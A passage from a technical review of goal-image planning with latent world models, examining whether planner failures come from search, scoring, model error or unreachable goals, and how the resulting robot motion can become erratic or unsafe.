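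Researchers can also test the distance measure by replacing the predictor with the simulator, which makes every prediction correct. *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* (2026) did this on 150 PushT goals. The planner reached 130 of them with the usual distance between image features, and 141 and 139 with two distances based on marked points in the image. In the most common failure with the usual distance, the pusher ended at its goal but the block was out of place.

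You et al., who measured latent and walking distances in TwoRoom, also replaced the learned model's predictions with perfect ones there. With the plain latent distance, perfect predictions lowered success by 5 to 8 points. With their distance based on paths through neighbouring latent states, the planner solved every problem when predictions were perfect. On Cube and PushT, perfect predictions raised success by 7 to 24 points with the path-based distance. Prediction errors therefore matter on these tasks too, but on TwoRoom a poor distance measure hid their effect.

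### Targets beyond the end of the plan

A planner can fail even without an encoder or a learned predictor. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, gave a CEM planner the real simulator on 16 Metaworld tasks and scored each candidate plan by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from the target. The planner simulated five steps, executed the first and searched again. It succeeded in 92 percent of trials when the target lay five steps ahead, but in only 41 percent when the target lay 20 steps ahead.

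The simulator makes no prediction errors, so model exploitation cannot explain these failures. Alrasheed and colleagues point out that a robot may have to move its gripper away from the target position before it can grasp an object. If the plan ends before this detour helps, the detour scores worse than doing nothing useful. Many candidate plans may also end at similar distances from a remote target, so their scores barely differ.

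A planner using a learned world model built on V-JEPA 2.1 reached targets 20 steps ahead in 40 percent of trials, almost the same rate as with the simulator. This does not prove that the learned model's errors were harmless, because the planner with the learned model used latent distances instead of physical ones, and the two planners may have failed on different trials.

In a separate test with images of the completed task, extending the learned model's rollout from 5 to 30 steps raised success from 30 to 52 percent, or to 47 percent when both planners used the same amount of computation. But a short rollout can also work. Singh's planner simulated only 25 steps towards goals 100 steps away and reached 98 percent of them, because its new distance measure reflected the route through the door.

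### Good plans that the search never tries

Jia and colleagues tested whether the search or the model's score caused each failure. They took a plan known to work, such as the recorded actions that produced the goal image, and computed its predicted cost. They call the failure a search failure if this cost was lower than that of every candidate the search had tried, because the planner would have chosen the working plan if it had sampled it. They call every other case a scoring failure.

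On PushT, 17 of 20 failures in the first set of tasks were search failures. In one of them, a working plan had a predicted cost of 0.091, while the best recorded candidate had 0.33. Jia and colleagues also executed 900 candidates for each task. Only 3 of the 20 failed tasks had a successful candidate, so choosing better among the same candidates could have rescued at most those 3.

The proportions were similar on separate evaluation tasks, with 29 search failures out of 34 for DINO-WM and 23 out of 28 for JEPA-WM. When the researchers doubled the distance to the goal on PushT, half of DINO-WM's failures became scoring failures.

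On Metaworld, the working plan never had the lowest predicted distance to the goal. The distance measure itself was sound there. Between a successful and a failed outcome, the true distance was lower for the success 94 percent of the time, but the predicted distance was lower for it only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, two models trained on real robot data also had mostly scoring failures.

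Yin and colleagues changed only how CEM samples actions. In the PushT training data, the five actions within a block are similar, so their average has a spread of 0.89. CEM draws the five actions independently, so their random differences largely cancel and their average has a spread of only 1/√5, or 0.45. The search therefore tries few plans with the sustained movements that appear in the data.

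The new search draws one action per block and repeats it five times. Over 1,188 trials with three models on PushT, Wall and PointMaze, it reduced failures from 135 to 61, a drop of 55 percent (at least 38 percent at 95 percent confidence). For DINO-WM on Wall, failures fell from 13 to 2. Switching to a newer predictor while keeping the old search avoided only 2 of those 13 failures.

A control experiment supports the explanation. When Yin and colleagues repeated actions but started with the smaller spread of 0.45, the benefit disappeared. On PushT, the better search mainly fixed trials that had ended with the block in place but the pusher out of place. With JEPA-WM, these failures fell from 18 to 5, while other failures stayed at 16.

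*IMWM* (2026) also attributes failures to the search. Replacing the learned predictor with the simulator hardly improved success on one task and slightly reduced it on another. But the planner still measured distance in latent space, so a poor distance measure could also have caused the remaining failures, as it did in TwoRoom.

### How many failures exploitation can explain

Jia and colleagues' count of scoring failures gives the most direct estimate of model error. A plan that produced the goal image has a true cost of about zero, so a failed plan can have a lower predicted cost only if the model is wrong about at least one of the two plans.

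| Task and model | Failures | Scoring failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 34 | 5 | 15% |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 28 | 5 | 18% |
| Wall, DINO-WM | 25 | 6 | 24% |

On Metaworld the share is 100 percent. These shares only approximate the share of failures caused by exploitation, and they can be too high or too low. The model may have predicted the failed plan correctly and overestimated the cost of the working one, which is a prediction error but not exploitation. A region with falsely low costs may also have drawn the samples away from a working plan, which the method would count as a search failure.

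The 55 percent of failures that Yin and colleagues attribute to search can include exploitation, because they count every failure that another planner could avoid as a search error, even when the original planner returned a plan that the model overrated. Exploitation probably explains few of the PushT failures that another planner avoided, since CEM's original plans stayed within the range of the training actions in the 24 tasks they checked. There is no such check for Wall, where Tian and colleagues traced many failures of longer searches to exploitation.

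The studies disagree most clearly about Metaworld. Jia and colleagues attribute failures to prediction errors, while Alrasheed and colleagues found that a perfect predictor did hardly better than a learned one when the target was 20 steps away. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Jia and colleagues used short tasks that one plan can complete, so a planner with an accurate model could have identified a working plan. In Alrasheed and colleagues' experiment, no five-step plan could reach the target, and even correct predictions gave the planner little guidance.

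The results for PushT are harder to reconcile. In the same-start test, DINO-WM's predictions made the ranking much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.28 for predicted costs and 0.56 for true costs, yet most failures on PushT were search failures. A model may misrank candidates that are almost equally good, which the same-start test measures, and still rank a much better plan above them, which the known working plan tests.

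Adding up the shares from different studies would also be a mistake, because the effect of fixing one component depends on the others, as the TwoRoom trials with perfect predictions showed.

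## Experiments with goals that cannot be reached

A direct test would be to give a latent-distance planner a goal that no action sequence can reach, record the predicted cost of its final plan, and execute that plan. Two studies from November 2026 come close to this test. In one, an accident during the trial makes the goal unreachable. In the other, the goal image shows an object missing from the scene. Neither reports the costs a latent-distance planner predicts once the goal is unreachable.

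### Losing the goal on thin ice

Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, built simulated tasks with accidents that nothing can undo. In their simplest example, an agent can cross a patch of ice or walk around it. They count time in blocks of five actions, and a trial lasts 50 blocks. Crossing takes 10 blocks, but half the time the ice breaks and the agent stays in the hole until the trial ends. The detour always takes 20 blocks. A fall costs the whole trial, so the expected times are

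crossing: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 blocks

detour: 20 blocks.

The detour is better here, but crossing would be better if the agent were less likely to fall. If the agent falls with probability p, crossing takes 10 + 40p blocks on average, which is less than the detour's 20 when p is below 0.25.

A standard latent planner crosses the ice anyway. LeWM predicts a single next latent state for each block of actions, and training with squared error pulls that prediction towards the average of all the states that could follow. When the agent could either stay on the ice or fall into the hole, the average matches neither outcome and doesn't show a fall. In recorded moments that ended in a fall, a classifier trained to recognise fallen agents labelled LeWM's prediction as "not fallen".

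The latent distance causes a separate problem because it does not measure whether the agent can still move. It can be smaller for an agent that has fallen in and is stuck 5 blocks from the goal than for one that is 5 blocks into the detour, even though the second agent has 15 blocks left and will reach the goal.

Chowdhury and colleagues ran nine tasks with 200 trials each. The table gives success rates for three planners. The first, LeWM's published planner, makes a single prediction for each plan and scores it by latent distance. The second also uses LeWM's single prediction but scores it with a learned estimate of the time left to the goal. The third, their own CoLaP, samples eight possible futures for each plan and averages the estimated times.

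| Task | Chance event | LeWM planner | Single prediction, learned time | CoLaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom-Trap | Agent falls through ice | 75.0% | 77.5% | 99.5% |
| TwoRoom-Bridge | Agent falls at one of two doors | 39.0% | 57.5% | 83.5% |
| TwoRoom-Slip | Random pushes, all reversible | 93.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| TwoRoom-LockedDoor | One of two doors is locked | 0.0% | 60.5% | 71.0% |
| Reacher-Thin | Arm breaks on a narrow patch | 60.5% | 67.5% | 92.0% |
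| Reacher-Hazard | Arm breaks on a wider patch | 57.0% | 69.0% | 90.5% |
| PushT-Pit | Block falls into a pit | 37.5% | 14.5% | 13.5% |
| PushT-Pusher | Pusher falls into a pit | 46.0% | 36.0% | 50.5% |
| Cube-Drop | Cube slips into a hole | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Average | | 45.4% | 53.6% | 66.8% |

On the Trap, Bridge and two Reacher tasks, the single-prediction planner solved at least 99.5 percent of problems when the hazard was off, so the hazard causes almost all of its failures on those tasks. The PushT and Cube results are much weaker evidence about irreversible accidents, because even with the hazard off, the same planner solved only 19.5 percent of the Pit problems, 50.5 percent of the Pusher problems and none of the Cube problems.

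A further experiment on the Trap, Bridge and Reacher tasks tested fixes for the two faults separately and together. Average success was 55.4 percent with one prediction and the latent distance. It rose to 61.9 percent with several sampled futures alone, 67.9 percent with the learned time estimate alone, and 88.9 percent with both. On Reacher-Hazard, combining sampled futures with the latent distance lowered success from 56.0 to 44.5 percent. Predicting an accident is therefore of little use if the planner still gives the broken arm a good score because it ended up near the goal.

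### An average is a different kind of error

In the previous sections, a search looked through many plans and settled on one that the model misjudged. The ice causes optimism without any such search. If a model predicts the exact average of the possible outcomes, then

average true cost = predicted cost + variance of the outcomes,

where the variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their own average. The model underestimates the cost of a risky plan by exactly this variance.

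Suppose the latent state is one number and the goal is 0. A risky plan ends at 0 or 4 with equal probability. The model predicts 2, so the predicted cost is 4. The true cost is either 0 or 16, which averages 8. The difference of 4 between the average true cost and the predicted cost is the variance of the final state. A safe plan that always ends at 2.5 has a predicted and true cost of 6.25. The planner picks the risky plan even though its average true cost is higher, and it would do so even if these were the only two candidates.

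Chowdhury and colleagues prove that no amount of search can make up for the missing information. A second version of the ice task illustrates the proof. In this version, crossing is always safe, but its first step leads to a latent state equal to the average of "crossing" and "fallen". A model that predicts only averages makes the same predictions in both versions, so the planner crosses with the same probability q in both. On average, it loses 10(1 − q) blocks to needless detours in the safe version and 10q blocks by crossing in the dangerous one. The two losses add up to 10 blocks however long the planner searches.

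Their measurements are consistent with this. They gave the single-prediction planner 6,000 to 6,600 samples per iteration instead of 300. The share of trials with falls went from 42.5 to 41.0 percent on Bridge, from 32.5 to 30.5 percent on Reacher-Thin, from 24.0 to 25.0 percent on PushT-Pusher and from 22.5 to 12.5 percent on Trap. If the falls came from rare errors that only a thorough search finds, the extra samples should have made them more common.

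A developer can tell the two problems apart by restoring the simulator and executing the same plan many times with fresh randomness. A plan that crosses the ice succeeds in some runs and fails in others, while a plan that exploits a wrong prediction in a deterministic task fails every time. Recording more data around the wrong prediction can correct it, but with more recordings of the ice, the model still predicts an average, though a more accurate one.

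The goal in these experiments is still reachable when the planner chooses to cross, so they mostly show how a planner makes its goal unreachable. After the accident, the simulator freezes the agent or the object, and Chowdhury and colleagues do not measure the planner's later plans. In the navigation and Reacher tasks, those plans could not move anything, whereas a real arm that has just broken a glass can still move.

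Cube-Drop suggests one thing that could happen when the goal cannot be reached. The robot arm fills most of the image, and LeWM's latent state barely changes when the cube moves. The planner drops the cube and moves the arm into the pose shown in the goal image. With the cube in the hole, the arm could still match that pose, and both the predicted and the true cost could be low. The fault would then lie in the encoder, and optimism, the amount by which the predicted cost falls below the true cost, would be too small to reveal it.

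### A goal image with a missing object

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, gave a real robot arm a goal that was unreachable from the start. The goal image showed a banana in a bowl, but there was no banana on the table. Their planner does not use the ordinary latent distance. It relies on a predictor that learned to remove noise from the latent state of a future image, given the current images and a plan. To score a plan, the planner adds noise to the goal's latent state and lets the predictor remove it:

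energy = average of ‖restored goal − goal‖² over several noise levels.

If the plan is likely to lead to the goal, the predictor restores the goal well from the noisy input and the energy is low. At the highest noise level, the input contains no information about the goal, so the predictor returns the plan's average outcome and the energy equals the usual squared latent distance. At lower noise levels, the energy can distinguish a plan that sometimes reaches the goal from one that always ends halfway.

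In all 10 trials without the object, the energy of every candidate plan stayed above the level at which the task counts as finished, so the planner never falsely predicted that the arm would reach the goal. The arm did not move. The high energies do not fully explain this, because CEM always returns a plan, however high its energy. The robot also computes the energy of doing nothing and stops when that value levels off. This rule may have kept the arm in place, since nothing in the scene could lower the energy.

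Hu and colleagues report no latent-distance result for the missing object, so the trials do not show how a latent-distance planner would have behaved. They compared the energy and the latent distance on the arm only in tasks with reachable goals, where planning with the energy completed 85 of 100 trials from a goal image and planning with the latent distance completed 60. The latent distance to an image with a banana might also have stayed high.

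Ten trials without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 percent. The search had few chances to find an error, because it tried only three rounds of 96 candidates, compared with 9,000 candidates in a typical LeWM search, and kept every action within three standard deviations of the average training action. A missing banana is also a large visible difference, so even the best attainable scene may be far from the goal in latent space, and only a large error could hide that distance. If a closed door made the goal unreachable instead, the goal image would look quite ordinary.

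A search can also exploit the energy. In a navigation task with reachable goals, Hu and colleagues planned with an existing world model and measured how far the planned path strayed from the recorded one. The error was 1.12 after one round of CEM, 1.31 after three rounds, and 1.52 when gradient descent refined the plan. They explain that further search moves plans into regions without training data, where the energy is low "for reasons unrelated to the goal". When they penalized plans that were unlike the recorded ones, the error was 1.08 after three rounds and 1.10 with gradient descent.

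The energy does seem to carry some information about which goals can be reached. In another test on the arm, the robot received images of three goals, and the order of their energies matched the order in which it could reach them in 9 of 10 scenes.

### Doors that close while another stays open

Both studies also include a blocked door, but the agent can always get through another one. In the locked-door task of Chowdhury and colleagues, the simulator locks one of two doors at random, and the agent can visit a switch that shows which one is locked. LeWM's planner never reached the goal in 200 trials. Many failures in this task can be explained without false predictions, because even a planner with the real simulator and exact travel times succeeded in only 59.0 percent of trials when it had to commit to one action sequence. It succeeded in 87.0 percent when the plan could depend on what the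 agent observed.

Hu and colleagues changed the Wall task so that the wall has two identical-looking openings, one of which blocks the agent. The goal lies just behind the wall, halfway between the openings. The DINO-WM planner, which uses the latent distance, reached the goal in 19 of 50 trials, compared with 43 for planning with the energy. In 24 of its 31 failures, the agent ended against the wall directly opposite the goal. A plan through an opening has an even chance of leading past the wall or against it, and the average of those two places is further from the goal than the spot directly opposite it, so the planner chose that spot, which the agent was certain to reach.

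If both openings were closed, that spot at the wall might be the reachable point closest to the goal. A planner with a perfect model would then stop there too, as in the barrier example, and only the predicted cost would show whether a planner had exploited errors in its model.

### Goals beyond the end of the plan

A single plan may be unable to reach a goal that the robot can reach by replanning. Hu and colleagues measured how the cost varies across plans in that situation. They took 50 stretches of recorded movement from CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with a robot arm, and chose goals 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds ahead. They replaced the first recorded movement with each of 441 alternatives on a grid extending 6 cm in each direction, and computed the cost of every version.

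The results below are for a model trained to predict at most 0.5 seconds ahead. The rank is the share of alternatives that had a lower cost than the recorded movement, so 0 is best and 0.5 is chance.

| Goal ahead by | Rank, latent distance | Cheapest movement, distance from the recorded one | Rank, energy | Cheapest movement, distance from the recorded one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.003 | 0.4 cm | 0.004 | 0.5 cm |
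| 1 s | 0.385 | 6.1 cm | 0.410 | 6.2 cm |
| 2 s | 0.467 | 6.6 cm | 0.530 | 7.2 cm |

When the goal was 2 seconds away, neither cost favoured movements towards it any longer. A movement picked at random from the grid would lie less than 5 cm from the recorded one on average, so the lowest-cost movements tended towards the edge of the range. This suggests that a planner may choose large movements when the goal is out of range, although these movements were not executed in the test. With models trained to predict 2 seconds ahead, the rank stayed below 0.04 at all three distances. On the real arm, with the goal 2 seconds away, the short-range model completed 3 of 10 trials and the long-range model completed 9.

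Alrasheed and colleagues found the same dependence on distance with a perfect simulator, so it can occur without model error. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) reports that CEM succeeds less often as the goal moves further away, on every task studied, and argues that the cause can be the planner's target rather than the model's predictions. All of these goals are reachable with enough time. The results show how a planner can fail to head towards a goal, which is a different problem from wrongly predicting that it will reach one.

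### Reachable goals that the training data lacked

A planner can also fail because the goal is unfamiliar, so a test with unreachable goals has to rule out that explanation. In the TwoRoom experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, the success rate in a reachable corner was 37 percent when the training data from that corner was removed and 87 percent when data was removed at random. Those rates were for models trained for three passes through the data. After five passes, they were 44.0 and 83.2 percent.

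The size of the gap is uncertain. In an earlier set of models trained separately, success was 54.7 percent with the corner removed and 66.0 percent with random removal, a difference of 11 points instead of 50. Training on transitions from the trials raised the two lower rates to 56.0 and 62.8 percent. But training on shuffled transitions, which taught the predictor the wrong outcomes, still raised them to 46.4 and 55.6 percent, so only part of the improvement came from learning how the corner works. Zhang and colleagues report success rates but not predicted costs for these goals. In the failed trials, the model may have falsely predicted that the plan would reach the goal, or the plan's predicted cost may still have been high.

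*Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model made the opposite mistake. The agent moves through FourRooms, a grid of 13 by 13 cells. During data collection, each episode ended when the agent reached the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded transitions started from the goal cell. The encoder then misplaced that cell. Positions decoded from the latent states were off by 10.5 cells for the goal and by about 0.005 for every other cell.

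The training data never showed the agent at the goal, so no imagined plan could end there, and the success rate was zero. The usual checks of prediction and position accuracy looked perfect because their data also left out the goal. Once the agent could walk through the goal during data collection, success rose to 100 percent. The model had wrongly ruled out a reachable goal. A high predicted cost therefore does not prove that a goal is unreachable, and a robot that gives up whenever the cost stays high would have given up on this one.

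World models can perform poorly when familiar places and actions appear in new combinations. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on standard tasks and tested them on eight variants with different goals. In PushT recordings, a dot far from the block almost always moves towards it. In one variant, the dot must avoid the block instead. This takes only ordinary movements, yet models trained on PushT did poorly. When recordings nearly always pair a situation with the same action, a model can learn to predict what usually happens next and ignore the action it receives.

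The same tendency could produce false arrivals when a door is closed. If every recorded dot that enters the doorway comes out on the other side, the model may predict that a dot will get through whether the door is open or closed. Nam and colleagues did not test this because they designed all their goals to be reachable.

### A direct test with a closed door

TwoRoom would suit a direct test because closing its only door makes every goal in the other room unreachable.

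1. Train LeWM on episodes in which the door is sometimes open and sometimes visibly closed, so that neither scene is new to the model.
2. Choose 200 starting positions, each with one goal in the same room and one in the other room. Run every problem with the door open and with the door closed. Draw the door in the goal image as it is in the current scene, since otherwise no attainable image could match the goal exactly.
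3. Set the arrival threshold on separate problems with reachable goals, so that 95 percent of the successful final plans have true costs below it.
4. Run CEM for 60 iterations. After 3, 10, 30 and 60 iterations, record the predicted cost of the current plan, restore the simulator and execute the plan without replanning.
5. Count a false arrival when the predicted cost is below the threshold but the dot does not reach the goal.

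The goal is unreachable only when it is in the other room and the door is closed. The other three combinations of door and goal are used to estimate how many false arrivals come from longer routes or from the closed door's appearance. In a hypothetical result, when the goal is in the same room, false arrivals occur in 4 percent of problems with the door open and 6 percent with it closed. When the goal is in the other room, they occur in 10 percent with the door open and 35 percent with it closed. Closing the door therefore adds 2 points when the goal is in the same room and 25 when it is in the other room, so unreachability accounts for about 23 points. With 200 problems per combination, a measured rate of 20 percent would be accurate to within about 6 points.

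The adversarial rate cannot be used for unreachable goals, because it counts only problems that some iteration solves. The dot's position in the simulator, not the true cost, should determine whether it reached the goal. Singh found that for positions 20 to 40 units apart in TwoRoom, the squared latent distance was 13 percent smaller across the wall than within a room. A dot pressed against the wall might therefore have a true cost below the threshold without reaching the goal. Such cases should be counted separately, because the prediction may be correct and the error may come from the encoder.

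Repeating the count at several search lengths would help identify the cause. Every search needs some iterations to lower the cost, so the counts are most useful when compared with counts from the same starts with the door open.

| Explanation | False arrivals early in the search | False arrivals late in the search | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model correctly predicts that the door stops the dot | Rare | Rare | Small |
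| The model ignores the door | Common | Common | Large |
| The search finds isolated errors | Rare | Common | Large |
| The encoder confuses the goal with a place at the wall | Common | Common | Small |

The test should run both with and without a limit on the size of the actions. A limit keeps the search close to the recorded actions, but it can also change the results for other reasons. When Chowdhury and colleagues kept candidates within the allowed range on TwoRoom-Trap, the single-prediction planner's success rate fell from 77.5 to 60.0 percent.

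A second set of trials with replanning would show what the robot does while it keeps trying. A researcher could compare each closed-door trial with the open-door trial from the same starting position. Useful measurements include the size of the executed actions, the share of those actions outside the range of the training data, how much the plan changes from one search to the next, and how long the dot pushes against the wall. Comparing the closed-door trials with failed trials on reachable goals would show whether unreachable goals produce different behaviour or just more failures.

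Computing time is not a serious obstacle. A LeWM search with 10 iterations takes under a second, so 800 searches with 60 iterations each would take less than an hour and a half, plus the time to execute the plans.

Reacher would make a good second task, because LeWM's true cost ranks real outcomes almost perfectly there. A researcher could end each trial after 25 steps and set goals that the arm cannot turn to in that time. The goal images would be familiar, and the distance to the goal could grow in small increments. If ordinary prediction errors cause the false arrivals, the false arrivals should become rarer as the smallest attainable cost, D_min, increases. If they stay common at every distance, the model probably has a larger fault, such as predicting that the arm can turn faster than it can.

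## Erratic and unsafe actions in simulators and on robots

A false prediction of success can cause physical harm only once the robot executes the plan. The resulting motion can go wrong in three ways, each of which needs to be measured separately.

- Motion is ineffective if it takes time without bringing the robot closer to the goal. The distance to the goal before and after the plan shows this.
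- Motion is erratic if the commands are extreme or jerky, or if they keep reversing. A log of the commands is enough to detect it.
- Motion is unsafe if it causes a collision, excessive force, a broken limit or irreversible damage. Someone has to define these events for each task and record them with sensors or in the simulator.

An action can be ineffective, erratic or unsafe without being the other two. A robot that leans gently against a closed door is only ineffective, while one that moves its arm smoothly can knock over a glass while reaching its goal. Most of the studies described so far report success rates, which don't measure whether the robot knocked something over or moved jerkily on the way to the goal.

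### Why the predicted cost allows jerky commands

Latent planners can produce jerky motion even when the model makes no mistake. LeWM and DINO-WM predict one latent state for each block of five actions, and in simple tasks the outcome of a block depends mostly on the sum of its actions. Tian and colleagues tested this on TwoRoom by training networks to infer the actions from the latent states before and after a block. The networks recovered the sum almost perfectly (R² of 0.96), but predicted the individual actions no better than guessing their average (R² of −0.04).

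The blocks (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) both add up to 1 and lead to about the same predicted state, so the predicted cost is no lower for the smooth one.

CEM's sampling then adds random jerks. Where a difference between actions doesn't affect the cost, the 30 elites are a random sample, and their average lies about 1/√30, or 0.18, from the old mean. The spread stays near 1. Over 30 iterations these random steps add up to about √30 × 0.18 = 1, which is one standard deviation of the training actions if the planner normalizes them. The returned plan can therefore contain sizeable reversals that don't lower the cost. This estimate assumes that the order of actions within a block has no effect, which is less true on Reacher, where the actions are joint torques. The search described earlier, which repeats one action throughout each block, cannot produce such reversals within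 a block.

### Oversized actions and ordinary-looking ones

Model errors can lead a planner to choose extreme commands. On the Wall task, for example, the planner chose oversized actions because the model underestimated how far they would move the dot. In one example from Tian and colleagues, the plan from iteration 10 takes the dot to the goal, but the plan from iteration 30 leaves it on the wrong side of the wall. In simulation, the wall just stops the dot, but a real arm whose model had the same error would move further or faster than predicted.

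*The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case on PushT. CEM without limits on its actions drove the agent out of the arena, even though the goals were reachable. Ren and colleagues therefore restricted every action to ±4 standard deviations, a range that contains about 99.8 percent of the training actions. CEM's first samples come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which produces a number beyond ±4 only about once in 16,000 draws, so the search itself must have moved towards larger actions. Ren and colleagues mention the problem only to explain their settings and do not report how often it happened.

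A failing plan can also look ordinary. On Cube, only 3 percent of CEM's actions left the range of the training data, yet some final plans dropped the cube far from its target, which is harmless for a soft cube but would break a glass.

Tian and colleagues tested whether action size can be used to detect failing plans. On problems that an earlier iteration had solved, they compared later plans that still succeeded with later plans that failed. If one plan of each kind is picked at random, the failing plan has the larger maximum action 61 percent of the time on Wall and 50 percent of the time, which is chance, on Cube. The share of out-of-range actions is only a slightly better indicator, at 63 percent on Wall and 56 percent on Cube. An alarm for extreme commands would therefore miss many failures on Wall and nearly all of them on Cube.

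OGBench, the benchmark that includes Cube, clips every action to between −1 and 1 before executing it. If the planner does not apply the same limit, the model may score a command of 1.5 while the arm executes 1. The plan can then fail because the model and the simulator received different actions, even if the model would have predicted the clipped action's effect correctly.

### How much replanning recovers

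A robot can often correct a bad plan by observing the result and planning again. Tian and colleagues used only reachable goals to compare executing a single plan after a full search with following each benchmark's replanning procedure.

| Task | Success with one plan | Success with replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 39% | 88% |
| Cube | 64% | 70% |
| TwoRoom | 77% | 85% |

The improvement on Wall comes from two changes, because the replanning procedure also stops each search after 10 iterations, before success starts to decline. The first of these shorter searches solved 54 percent of the problems, so shortening the search accounts for 15 points of the improvement and the second plan for the other 34. The second plan solved about three quarters of the problems that the first had failed to solve.

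On Cube, the second plan helped much less. If the first plan succeeds as often as in the single-plan test, the second succeeds after about 6 of every 36 failures. Mistakes are probably harder to undo on Cube. A dot on the wrong side of the wall can go back through the door, but an arm that has dropped a cube must find it, grasp it again and carry it to the target within 25 actions.

These rates measure only how each trial ended. A trial counts as a success if the first plan caused a collision but the second reached the goal. Replanning can therefore greatly raise the success rate without making the first plan any safer.

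### Replanning towards an unreachable goal

If the goal is unreachable, no later plan can complete the task, and every new search is another chance to find an error in the model. In the barrier example, the robot starts at position 0, the barrier is at 1 and the goal is at 1.5. Each plan has two commands, and the robot executes both before searching again. Suppose the recordings include the barrier but no command larger than 1. The model has learned that the barrier stops ordinary moves, but it wrongly predicts that a single command of 2 or more carries the robot past it.

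| Search | Start | Commands | Predicted end | Real end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2, −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +2, −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | +2, −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each time, the first command drives the robot into the barrier and the second moves it back. The predicted cost is always 0, while the true cost alternates between 1 and 2.25. The true cost of waiting at the barrier would have been only 0.25. The motion is ineffective and erratic, and it is unsafe if the barrier is fragile.

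This trace is inferred from how the search works, not recorded from a trial. Other model errors would lead to different behaviour, such as the steady pushing described earlier for a model that ignores the barrier. With more dimensions and many small faults in the model, the search might find a different fault from each new position, so the commands could change direction from one plan to the next.

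Three common design choices would affect this behaviour, although the arguments for them are also inferences.

Some planners start each search from the unused part of the previous plan (a warm start). This should reduce sudden changes of direction, because the new plan resembles the old one, but it also preserves any error that the last search found. If a plan has five blocks, the robot executes one block at a time, and each search runs for 10 iterations, then the planner refines the last block in five successive searches, or 50 iterations, before the robot executes it. On Wall, success peaked after 11 iterations. Starting each search from scratch discards the old error, though the new search may find another.

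Limiting the size of each command would stop the robot in the example from ramming the barrier. With a limit of 1, the planner cannot reach the faulty region of the model, and its best remaining plan is to wait at the barrier. Commands could still swing from one extreme to the other, and preventing that requires a separate limit on the change between successive commands.

If the robot executed only the first command of each plan before searching again, it would stop reversing but keep ramming the barrier. After hitting the barrier, it would find a plan such as (+2, −1.5) and never execute the backward part. The PushT planner of Ren and colleagues searches again after every block of five simulator steps. If they used the same schedule without the action limit, frequent replanning did not keep the agent inside the arena.

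### Contacts in a blocked maze

An experiment from late 2026 provides some evidence on unsafe motion when a goal cannot be reached. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) used a CEM planner to steer a ball through a U-shaped maze towards a goal image. They placed a block at random in the maze's single corridor. In 41 of 150 episodes, the block lay between the start and the goal, which made the goal unreachable. In the other 109, the start and the goal were on the same side of the block. An episode ended when the ball reached the goal or touched a wall or the block, or after 60 actions of five pushes each.

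Without any safety system, at least 40 of the 41 episodes with unreachable goals ended in contact with a wall or the block, assuming no episode counts as both kinds of contact. Mootz and colleagues do not report contacts separately for reachable and unreachable goals, but this number follows from their other figures. The ball reached 72 percent of the 109 reachable goals, and none of those 109 episodes ran out of time, so the other 30 or 31 ended in a contact. Of all 150 episodes, 37 percent ended at a wall and 11 percent at the block, which makes 71 to 73 episodes after allowing for rounding. Subtracting the 30 or 31 with reachable goals leaves at least 40 with unreachable ones.

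| Goal | Episodes | Ended in a contact |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 109 | 30 or 31 (28%) |
| Unreachable | 41 | 40 or 41 (at least 98%) |

The difference is large, but part of it is unavoidable. An episode with an unreachable goal cannot end in success, so the ball keeps moving until it touches something or the time runs out. If every action carries a 5 percent risk of contact, an episode that reaches its goal after 6 actions has a 26 percent chance of contact, and an episode that runs for 60 actions has a 95 percent chance. Contact can therefore be more likely when the goal is unreachable even if each action is no more dangerous, because a robot that does not recognize that its goal is unreachable keeps acting for longer.

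The groups also differ in distance. A goal beyond the block is usually further along the corridor, and the ball has to pass more corners to reach it. When the goal was unreachable, at least 23 of the contacts were with a wall rather than the block, since at most 17 episodes ended at the block.

The contacts do not show that the planner falsely predicted success, either. The predicted cost contains no penalty for touching a wall, so the planner could choose a path that touches one even if its predictions were correct. A prediction error is likely for the block, however. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block. The planner's encoder gave the two scenes in a pair almost identical latent states, about 80,000 times closer together than the states of scenes from different pairs. A model that starts from such a state has almost no information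 about where the block is, and may well predict that the ball will pass through it.

### Filters that check each action

Since the planner's cost function ignores most dangers, engineers can add a latent safety filter, which checks each proposed action before the robot executes it and replaces any dangerous action with a safer one. Of the filter studies covered here, only the maze study used a goal-image planner. The others used trained policies or recorded human commands, so they show what filters can do but not how often a latent planner needs them.

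Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, explain the usual design. A classifier gives each latent state z a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure has occurred. The filter then estimates the smallest margin that the robot will encounter in the future if it acts as safely as possible:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), highest V(z′) over all actions},

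where z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts. If the current margin is 0.6 but the safest available action leads to a state with a value of 0.2, V is 0.2. A negative V means that the robot can no longer avoid failure. When a proposed action leads to a state whose value is below a small threshold, a backup policy takes over.

The filter learns V from the world model's predictions, so it is exposed to the same errors as the planner. In one demonstration, a simulated car drove towards an obstacle region that was missing from the training data. The model predicted that the car would jump from inside the region to a safe position, which made the approach seem harmless.

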